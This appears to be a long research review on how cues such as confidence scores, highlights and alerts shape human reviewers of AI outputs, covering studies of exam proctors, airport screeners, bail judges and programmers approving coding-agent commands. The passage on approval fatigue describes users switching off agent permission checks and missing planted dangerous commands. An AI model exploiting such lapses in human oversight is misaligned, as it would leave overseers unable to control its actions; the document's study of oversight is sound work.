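A useful confidence score is calibrated. Of the statements that a calibrated system rates 80% likely to be true, for example, about 80% are true. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how people respond to such scores. In the experiment, 1,501 American online workers each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, earning 35 cents for every correct answer. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search.

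A person who simply follows an AI's estimate of *x* will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so we can judge how well people use the score by comparing their accuracy with that figure. When the estimate was 50%, which gave them no help, participants used their own knowledge and research and were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

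Participants also spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, about 40% less when its estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. This is compatible with their reluctance to follow the AI, because people can put less effort into forming an opinion and still trust it too much. Participants were wrong about 16% of the statements they called certainly true and 29% of those they called certainly false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The reduced effort seems to have done little harm to the quality of participants' judgements.

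Jain and colleagues found that people relied on an AI too much, while Agarwal and colleagues found that they relied on it too little, but the two teams used different standards. If a reviewer sees 100 statements, each with a calibrated score of 90%, and has no way to check them, the best policy is to follow the AI, which gives 90 right answers. By Jain and colleagues' measure, the reviewer may still be over-relying, because an unaided person would probably have judged some of the other ten correctly. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study had a stronger reason to resist the AI than this reviewer does, since it was less accurate than they were on the sentences in question.

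A confidence score can increase acceptance even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI's certainty was high equally often for right and wrong verdicts. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. The claims differed in other ways too, so the score may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a badly calibrated score in a review tool could encourage people to accept errors.

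### Using confidence to choose what people review

Instead of showing the score, a team can use it to decide which cases need a person. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared showing and hiding the AI's estimates under two arrangements:

| | Estimate hidden | Estimate shown |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every statement | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest | 74.7% | 74.9% |

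Showing people the AI's estimate helped when they had to judge every statement. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no reliable difference. A simplified version with only three possible percentages worked as well as the exact estimate. Participants always saw the estimates as percentages, so the experiment doesn't show whether colours or wording would have changed their response.

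Jain and colleagues also improved accuracy by having people judge only the 280 sentences the AI was uncertain about. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate on the full set. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences unaided, and to 91.3% when people had search results and quoted evidence. The second improvement may partly reflect practice, because many of the raters with evidence had probably taken part in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is.

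Dividing the work this way means that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Going by Jain and colleagues' figures, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people would no longer see. In a dataset of labels, these errors may be acceptable because overall accuracy is higher. They would be harder to accept if one confident mistake could delete a company's records.

People also have less to add when the model is better. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on statements from the same database. With web access, it classified 86.4% correctly. They predict that people who saw its estimates and judged every statement would score 83.0%, lower than the AI alone. The best division of work would still give people about 14% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These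 predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

### What happens outside the highlights?

A highlight makes one part of the output more noticeable than the rest. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the pre-highlighted labels were answers that the form had already selected. Highlighting possible problems should help reviewers catch them, but may make reviewers less careful with the rest of the output.

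MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by researchers from MIT and the consulting company Accenture. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

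One group saw the draft without highlights. The "medium friction" group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and a list, in blue, of material requested in the prompt but missing from ChatGPT's draft. The "full friction" group also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or a trusted source.

| | No highlights | Errors and omissions (medium) | Errors, omissions and matching text (full) |
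|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first and second task | – | No significant difference | 43% and 61% |

People without highlights also missed 31% more errors than people with them in the first task, and 10% more in the second. The article doesn't give the number of errors each group missed, so these percentages don't show how reliable the reviewers were.

The researchers preferred medium highlighting because it improved detection without a statistically significant increase in time. The purple highlights didn't help people catch more omissions, and may have slowed them down by drawing attention to text that probably needed no correction. But a typical group had fewer than 50 people, so the medium version could also have added a good deal of time without the difference reaching significance.

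The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, but the article doesn't report results for them separately, which is its most important missing figure. If people caught fewer unhighlighted errors when other passages had highlights, the tool would have directed their attention to those passages but made them less vigilant in general. The article also doesn't report whether people removed correct statements because they were highlighted in orange.

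A working product might do less well. Accenture's innovation centre had developed the tool, but participants were told it was hypothetical, and the highlights were made partly by software and partly by people. The company also had an interest in the result. Chakraborty, its chief responsible AI officer, promoted the findings in *Fortune*, and Accenture sponsors some of *Fortune*'s AI events and newsletters.

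Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that the MIT researcher who worked on the project thinks participants may have been overconfident, because the highlights helped them but they didn't report feeling more aware of what errors to look for. But the participants may have been right, since the highlights showed them particular errors and they may have learned nothing about finding others.

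Studies of translation suggest that highlights help people find the errors that are marked. In *QE4PE* (2025), people correcting machine translations fixed 16–20% more planted critical errors with highlights than without. Most of the highlighting methods missed some of those errors, but even the weakest marked more than 62%. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) reports that highlights helped annotators find critical errors, especially a missing or added "not". Some annotators complained about false alarms, and one worried that relying on the highlights would make people less aware of errors elsewhere.

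Designers should also be concerned that an AI's clarifying questions may affect which errors reviewers notice. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reviewed AI responses containing planted violations of their requests, and in one version the AI also asked clarifying questions. People in that group found 23% of the violations adjacent to a question and 37% of the others. They may have assumed that the AI had taken care over anything it asked about. Overall detection did not differ reliably between people who saw the questions and people who didn't, so the questions may have shifted attention without reducing it overall.

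### When a cue replaces checking

A cue can help people distinguish right outputs from wrong ones only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Warren and colleagues' certainty score varied from claim to claim, but the variation didn't track the AI's mistakes, so the score couldn't help people find them. Bo and colleagues' highlighting of uncertain words may have the same weakness, since on the logic questions it made people less likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

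Even an informative cue may lead people to stop checking. A link to the relevant line in a court file lets the reviewer confirm a date in seconds. A confidence score of 95% gives the reviewer a good reason not to check, without making checking any easier. Skipping the check may be sensible if the score is reliable, but the reviewer then adds nothing to the AI's verdict.

Highlights can both help reviewers and decide for them in the same document. Suppose a document contains ten errors and a reviewer working without highlights finds half of them. A tool then highlights six of the errors. The reviewer finds five of those six, but reads the rest of the document less carefully and finds only one of the other four, instead of two. The total rises from five to six, so the tool would look successful in a trial that counted only the total. But the tool also missed three of the four errors that the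 reviewer still misses.

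## Do the effects hold for trained reviewers at work and over long use?

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students who used an unfamiliar screen for minutes or hours. Even the Accenture professionals, who caught more omissions with highlights, wrote only two summaries. Professional reviewers of AI outputs have training, guidelines and a supervisor, and they see the same screen thousands of times. Their training might make them harder to sway, but routine might make them check less carefully. The evidence about trained people at work comes mainly from exam proctors, airport security officers, judges and programmers, and only some of it concerns nudges.

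### Fake cheating alerts

The exam proctors who unknowingly upheld half of the fabricated alerts worked on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose scores affect university admissions and visas. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes that test of the proctors and a second one, run after their guidelines changed. The alerts were for copy-typing, which means transcribing a text instead of composing one. An AI model uses the rhythm of people's keystrokes to detect it, and flags about 1% of those who aren't doing it.

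For each test, Belzak and colleagues attached fake alerts to 170 randomly chosen past sessions in which the model had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. The fake alerts are therefore the most likely reason that proctors now found cheating in so many of these sessions.

The first test ran for two weeks from 30 January 2025. Under the guidelines at the time, proctors were to look for suspicious behaviour in the video, including irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. On 28 March, Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to apply the flag if they saw no suspicious behaviour. Removing the typing criterion may have mattered, because proctors could have taken an odd typing rhythm as confirmation of an alert that was itself based on typing. The second test ran from 15 to 31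 July.

| Alerts rejected (model estimates) | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All fake alerts | 50% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake alerts, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five of the fake alerts against Chinese test takers, compared with one in three for Western (American, Canadian or French) test takers. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may partly explain this gap, since 70% of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe. Under the revised guidelines, the gap between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer statistically significant, but the gap between Indian and Western test takers was.

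Each of these groups had only 15 to 30 test takers. Only the improvement for Chinese test takers was significant on its own. Belzak and colleagues also call the Western improvement significant in their discussion, but their results section gives a non-significant p-value of 0.104. With only 17 Chinese test takers, the gap may well still exist even though it is no longer significant.

The overall rise from 50% to 71% is statistically clear, but its cause is less certain. Belzak and colleagues compared two periods several months apart instead of randomly assigning proctors to guidelines, so other changes between the periods could have contributed. The second sample also had fewer Chinese test takers, which would have raised the rejection rate by two or three points even if proctors had behaved as before. All three authors worked for Duolingo, which has an interest in showing that its reviewers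 catch false alarms, although the first result does not reflect well on the company.

The results for genuine alerts are harder to interpret, because nobody established which of those alerts were correct. Suppose that 18 in every 100 were false alarms, that proctors rejected those as often as they rejected the fake alerts, and that they upheld every correct alert. They would then have rejected 9 of the 100 under the original guidelines and 13 under the revised ones, which are the figures that Belzak and colleagues report. In that case, the revision did not cause proctors to miss any more cheating. But the figures would be the same if every genuine alert were correct and each extra rejection were a missed case of cheating.

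The fake alerts may also have been easier to reject than real false alarms, which would involve someone whose typing did look unusual. The model had given the sessions in the fake alerts very low scores, equivalent on average to a probability of about 0.2%.

### A rule, or a reminder of one?

Ortmann Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, calls the revision a "simple copy change" and notes that the team changed neither the model nor the screen. But most of the revision was a rule rather than a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's nudges leave every option open, whereas the new text forbids proctors to uphold an alert when they have seen nothing suspicious. The screen still let them uphold such alerts, so the rule depended on their willingness to follow it.

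Part of the effect could have come from a reminder. Belzak and colleagues describe the proctor's job as treating the alert as preliminary and looking for independent evidence. If proctors already knew this, the revision mostly made an existing duty more prominent, and Hansen counts that part of a reminder as a nudge. Duolingo could separate the effect of prominence from that of the instruction itself by showing the sentence beside every alert to a random half of its proctors and leaving it only in the guidelines for the rest.

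The size of the change also suggests that the revision acted as a rule rather than a nudge. The American nudge units, which mostly reworded letters and emails, moved behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, while this revision was followed by a change of 21 points. Employees have more reason to act on new instructions than strangers have to act on a letter. The first test provides good evidence that an AI alert can sway trained reviewers, but the second therefore provides little evidence about whether a nudge can protect them.

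### What airports learned from planting threats

Airports have long measured how many threats their security officers miss by planting fake ones. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Officers press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows them whether the threat was planted. The American aviation regulator commissioned Maguire and Dunn to evaluate the method for officers who judge alarms from an automatic explosives detector, a job much like reviewing AI alerts.

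Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 officers. About 3% of bags contained one. They wanted to know how many images an officer must see before the score means anything, since one person may happen to get harder images than another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. If a set of images has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has reliability

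*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For example, doubling the number of images in a set with a reliability of 0.7 raises the reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. Officers needed about 100 images to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A score that can have consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the period.

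If a reviewer checked 200 AI outputs a day and 3% of them contained planted errors, the reviewer would see six planted errors a day and take about 17 working days to reach 100. Estimating a whole group's performance takes far fewer planted errors per person. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each tester's session. That is too few to identify the careful testers, but enough to estimate the average for all 1,053 to within about two percentage points.

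Officers' scores on planted images did predict how well they found real objects. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, and officers caught 79% of the items. The odds of catching an item were almost 50% higher for officers who scored one standard deviation higher. But officers found planted threats more often than real ones, so an officer who scores 90% probably misses more than a tenth of real threats.

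One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 officers a simulated task with 600 images from their airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poorly aligned threats were easier to spot, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Errors invented for an AI review queue could be similarly unrealistic, particularly if they are more blatant than the AI's real mistakes.

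A larger gap in the airport's records is that they lack a usable count of false alarms. An officer who stopped every bag would have found every planted threat, and the records would not reliably show how many harmless bags were stopped. Buser and colleagues note that systems that show complete, prepared images can include harmless bags too. An AI review team can similarly plant outputs it knows to be right alongside wrong ones, to measure both overcorrection and undercorrection.

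Planted threats also affect the performance they measure, as airports intend. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, so raising the number of threats and giving immediate feedback should keep officers alert. But an officer who presses the button and learns that the suspicious object wasn't planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe, which is one reason Buser and colleagues say planted images can't replace covert tests. Someone reviewing AI outputs could make the same mistake after flagging a real error and being told it wasn't part of the test.

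### Bail judges and the cost of being wrong

Judges have more training and independence than almost any other reviewers, but a recommendation can change their decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that nearly isolated the recommendation from the information behind it. After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Before June 2011, the officer could tell the judge whether a simple scoring algorithm rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or missing court as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The scoring stayed the same, and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

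Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. After the law, decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in low- and moderate-risk cases, where the rate had been 31%, than in high-risk cases. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. Their scores were nearly the same, but the law's recommendation applied only below the boundary. Defendants just below it were already 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail before the law, perhaps because of the different risk label, and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. That increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail.

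The law had also required officers to mention the risk level, so some judges may have been responding to new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and on that basis attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the boundary to the recommendation itself. Decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could probably have recognised these defendants as low-risk without an algorithm.

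Albright attributes the effect to judges' fear of blame. A judge who releases someone without bail looks bad if that person commits a crime, but less bad if the law recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly model people who face a penalty for departing from a recommendation. But Albright inferred this explanation from the pattern of decisions and did not measure what judges feared. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid the small effort of giving the officer a reason for overriding the recommendation, even one as short as "flight risk". In a later version of the abstract, Albright says more cautiously that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which covers all three explanations.

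Evidence from elections fits the blame explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election become much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and return to normal soon afterwards. But judges may just be harsher when voters are watching, whatever the algorithm recommends. If the blame explanation is right, the same screen could affect AI reviewers differently depending on whether managers ask them to account for overriding the AI, for agreeing with it when it was wrong, or for both.

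According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median Kentucky judge overruled the algorithm's recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. This small rise is compatible with Albright's larger figure, because many defendants who have to post money do so and are released anyway.

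The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 points in the first months and that more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they cover only the first two years. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) likewise found that risk scores influenced judges in felony sentencing but that judges seemed to use them less over time. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) criticises researchers for assuming without evidence that judges, police officers and other officials rely on such tools uncritically.

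### Approving an agent's next command

Programmers who supervise coding agents, by contrast, seem to accept more over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A general unwillingness to say no therefore can't explain the high approval rate for commands. A plan appears less often and affects the whole job, whereas a command is usually one of dozens of routine steps. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

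Anthropic calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue", and its experiment with planted commands gives some evidence of it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people guarding real projects might do better.

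Many users go further and remove the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. When people can disable friction, many of those it was meant to slow down will do so, and the approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. These figures describe a single product, and Anthropic published them while explaining why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check.

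### Getting used to a cue

A fall in attention during one session may be due to tiredness, which a break can relieve. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU lets airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although researchers know little about how performance changes over time. But habituation, a change in how people respond to a cue because they have encountered it many times, could persist after a night's sleep.

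Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out what an experiment would have to compare to detect it. Their paper offers theory and simulations, with no new data on people, and concerns AI assistance in general, but the same comparisons work for a cue on a review screen. Suppose a team randomly divides its reviewers into four groups and measures how many AI errors each group catches in month six. The figures are invented:

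| Group | Errors caught in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the cue | 50% |
| Gets the cue for the first time in month six | 62% |
| Has had the cue since month one | 54% |
| Had the cue until month six, then lost it | 46% |

The immediate effect is the gain for people who have just received the cue, here 12 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and those new users, a loss of 8 points. They add up to the global effect, the organisation's gain of 4 points from having used the cue all along. The last group shows what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Its members do 4 points worse than people who never had the cue, so they have come to depend on it.

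An experiment that shows people a cue for the first time can estimate only the immediate effect, because they have not yet had time to get used to it. In this example, that effect is three times as large as the lasting one. An experiment could also underestimate the lasting benefit, if a cue confuses people at first but helps once they have learned to use it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance, and only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

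In a common design, each reviewer sees the cue on a random half of their outputs. Running such an experiment for longer doesn't show what would happen with the cue always on or always off, because by month six every reviewer is partly used to the cue, and their work on the other half may also have changed. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning whole people to schedules instead. Some always have the cue, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. With five time points, this takes ten groups, so a team of 20 reviewers would have two people in each.

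The experiments on forcing functions, highlights and confidence scores lasted from minutes to days, so they don't show whether the effects last for months. In Jain and colleagues' study, though, quoted evidence stopped reliably helping raters on hard sentences as they gained practice. Duolingo's second test comes closest to evidence from a longer period. It began three and a half months after the guidelines changed, so the 71% wasn't a first reaction to the new wording. But Belzak and colleagues didn't measure the rate straight after the change, so it could have been higher in April and already falling by July.

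A review team could find out with a smaller version of Wang and Baiocchi's design, in which some reviewers have the cue from the start, some get it after three months and some lose it after three months. The team would plant outputs it already knew to be right or wrong, so that it could score the reviewers' judgements. With six planted errors a day, each reviewer would see about 120 a month, enough to track the groups over time and give a first indication of each person's performance.

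## Does a cue improve judgement or only make reviewers stricter or more lenient?

A team can plant outputs it knows to be correct or incorrect and measure what share of each its reviewers reject. Many cues raise both rates or lower both. Reviewers who reject more of everything will catch more errors, but they could do that without a cue by deciding to be stricter. Signal detection theory separates how strict reviewers are from how well they distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

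### Two curves and a line

Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. Plotted, these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold on this scale and rejects every output above it. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The decision threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

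Nobody can observe the curves directly, but we can estimate both quantities from two rates. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the curve below it. So *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then

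d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A reviewer with a *c* above zero needs a lot of evidence before rejecting an output and so leans towards accepting, while one with a *c* below zero leans towards rejecting. An imaginary reviewer who rejects 10% of outputs at random has *H* = *F* = 0.10, which gives a d′ of 0 and a *c* of 1.28. One who catches 8 of 10 errors and rejects 12 of 90 correct outputs has a d′ of 1.95 and a *c* of 0.13.

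The formulas don't work for a reviewer who accepts everything, because *z*(0) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each number of outputs. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It can mislead when errors are rare. With 10 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking gets *H* = 0.045 and *F* = 0.005, and therefore a d′ of 0.85. Planting equal numbers of right and wrong outputs avoids this problem.

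### The Duolingo rates

We can illustrate the calculation with Belzak and colleagues' figures for exam proctors, where the AI's output is an alert and the proctor rejects it by dismissing it. The fake alerts were wrong, so *H* is the share of fake alerts that proctors dismissed. If we treat every genuine alert as correct, *F* is the share of genuine alerts that proctors dismissed.

| | *H* | *F* | d′ | *c* |
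|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Revised guidelines | 0.71 | 0.13 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| If only the threshold had moved | 0.71 | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0.12 |

Under the original guidelines, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.09) is −1.34, so d′ is 1.34 and *c* is 0.67. Under the revised guidelines, *z*(0.71) is 0.55 and *z*(0.13) is −1.13, so d′ is 1.68 and *c* is 0.29. Proctors became more willing to reject alerts, and they also seem to have become better at telling fake alerts from genuine ones.

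The last row of the table shows what would have happened if proctors had only become more willing to dismiss alerts. With d′ fixed at 1.34, an *H* of 0.71 requires *z*(*F*) to be 0.55 − 1.34 = −0.79, so *F* would be about 0.22. Proctors would have dismissed about 22% of the genuine alerts, but they actually dismissed 13%.

This comparison suggests better discrimination but doesn't prove it. The observed change in d′ was 0.34. With 170 fake alerts in each test, chance alone would typically shift that figure by about 0.14, even if the rates for genuine alerts were exact. The two tests were also months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have caused the change.

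Assuming that every genuine alert was correct makes little difference to the result. If 10% of them were false and proctors dismissed those as often as the fake ones, d′ would have risen from 1.70 to 2.06, a slightly larger gain.

The assumption that both curves are equally wide is harder to defend. The fake alerts all came from sessions with no sign of cheating, so they may have looked much alike, while genuine alerts may have ranged from blatant copying to doubtful cases. If suspicion varied about 2.6 times as much among genuine alerts as among fake ones, a change of threshold alone could explain both pairs of rates. That would be a large difference, but two pairs of rates aren't enough to rule it out. Some researchers use A′, a measure that doesn't assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing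 Information Quality* (2025) applies it to explanations from recommender systems. The proctors' A′ rises from 0.82 to 0.87, which also suggests an improvement but is calculated from the same two pairs of rates.

Combining the proctors' verdicts creates another problem. If some proctors dismiss most alerts and others dismiss hardly any, the d′ calculated from their combined verdicts will be lower than a typical proctor's. Clearer guidelines might make their thresholds more alike, which would raise the combined d′ without making any proctor better at spotting false alerts.

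### When do the extra catches pay for the extra mistakes?

Even a cue that improves discrimination can do more harm than good if nearly all the outputs are right. Suppose a share *p* of the alerts in a queue are false. With the revised guidelines, proctors dismiss an extra 0.21*p* of all alerts correctly and an extra 0.04(1 − *p*) wrongly. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the change pays when

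0.21*p* > 0.04(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.04/0.25 = 16%.

If only the threshold had moved, wrongful dismissals would have risen by about 0.13(1 − *p*), and the change would have been a net benefit only when more than 37% of alerts were false.

The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If wrongly accusing an honest test taker is five times as bad as missing a cheat, the gain becomes 1.05*p* and the break-even point falls to 0.04/1.09, or about 4%. If missing a cheat is five times as bad, the break-even point rises to about 49%. Someone has to choose this ratio before anyone can judge whether the cue is worth having, and the choice depends on the organisation's values as well as the data.

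The 16% break-even point applies to a queue where reviewers have exactly the rates in the table. Duolingo's own is probably nearer 10%, because some of its genuine alerts may have been false, in which case some of the extra dismissals counted as mistakes were correct. The 10% estimate assumes that proctors dismissed these false alerts as readily as the fake ones.

### Cues that look the same on right and wrong outputs

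A standing reminder, such as "AI makes mistakes", appears on every screen. If it makes every output look slightly more suspicious, both curves move together and the distance between them stays the same. More outputs cross the threshold, just as they would if the reviewer had lowered it. The reminder doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so it can raise d′ only by making reviewers check more or check differently.

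More checking can greatly increase the share of errors a reviewer catches. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a version of Claude checked short drafts of company results against official filings. It caught none of the planted errors when it couldn't look up any figures, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. These rates don't show how often it rejected sound drafts, and the reviewer wasn't a person. But a standing cue that led people to look up more figures could improve their judgement in the same way.

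The revised Duolingo guidelines, which were also the same for every alert, may have worked by making proctors look for evidence other than typing.

A cue's wording can vary from case to case without giving any information about errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested such a cue on five AI models acting as reviewers. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke one, and customer reviews on the screen always revealed the error. The researchers added accounts of the checks the recommending system had supposedly made, which were equally reassuring whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The AI reviewers still caught over 99% of the errors, but longer accounts made some of them reject more good recommendations. In the most affected model, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the two strongest models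 hardly changed.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because a stricter threshold would normally raise both rates, and the catch rate, already close to 100%, had little room to rise. The result also concerns software, whereas people might find a long account of careful checking reassuring.

### Cues that vary with the output

A highlight, alert or confidence score can raise d′ directly if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.34 and a cue has a d′ of 1.00 by itself. If their errors are unrelated and the reviewer gives the cue and their own judgement the right weights, the combined d′ is √(1.34² + 1.00²), or 1.67. This gain is almost as large as the one after Duolingo's revision.

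Paying attention to such a cue can also make the reviewer's judgements worse. If the cue is unrelated to the errors but the reviewer gives it as much weight as their own impression, it adds only noise, and d′ falls to 1.34/√2, or 0.95. Even a good cue does harm in the cases where it is wrong, as when Jain and colleagues' raters saw the assistant's mistaken verdicts. Whether a cue helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and whether the reviewer would have made the same mistakes anyway.

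*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out how an ideal reviewer would use an alarm that is only sometimes right. The reviewer needs two thresholds for rejecting an output, one for when the alarm is triggered and one for when it isn't. Outputs that trigger the alarm are more likely to be wrong, so the reviewer should need less further evidence to reject them. A change of threshold therefore improves the reviewer's overall discrimination if it happens on the right cases.

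People sometimes rely on a cue that doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. By design, the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Seeing that the conclusions agreed made participants follow the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing that the conclusions disagreed didn't change how often participants followed the advice.

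Mishra and colleagues show that a case-specific cue can increase acceptance without helping people find errors. Because the advice was usually right, following it more often also tends to raise accuracy, which makes the cue look more useful than it is. The participants' habit of trusting agreement between two sources may still serve them well elsewhere, because in most real systems such agreement probably makes an answer more likely to be right.

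Recommendations can have a similar effect on people's thresholds. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI help, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Here, *c* measures how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was present, not before they rejected the AI's answer. It was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw recommendations than in the group without AI. It did not reliably change for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. The groups did not reliably differ in d′ or overall accuracy.

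Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift. Each person had only ten scored trials, after ten for training, which is few for estimating d′, so the study could have missed a modest difference in discrimination. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about such puzzles than others. They cite the finding that this knowledge was unrelated to the threshold. That does not show that recommendations moved knowledgeable people's thresholds just as far.

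### Why accuracy and agreement can mislead

Accuracy depends on the mix of outputs, so it can fall even when discrimination improves. With the rates in the Duolingo table, the revision would lower accuracy from 90% to 87% in a queue where 2% of alerts are false, but raise it from 75% to 81% in one where 40% are false.

The agreement rate, or how often people accept the AI's answer, is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. If six of nine outputs are right, someone who accepts exactly those six scores 100%. Someone who accepts the three wrong ones and three of the right ones has the same agreement rate but scores 33%.

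### Measures of appropriate reliance

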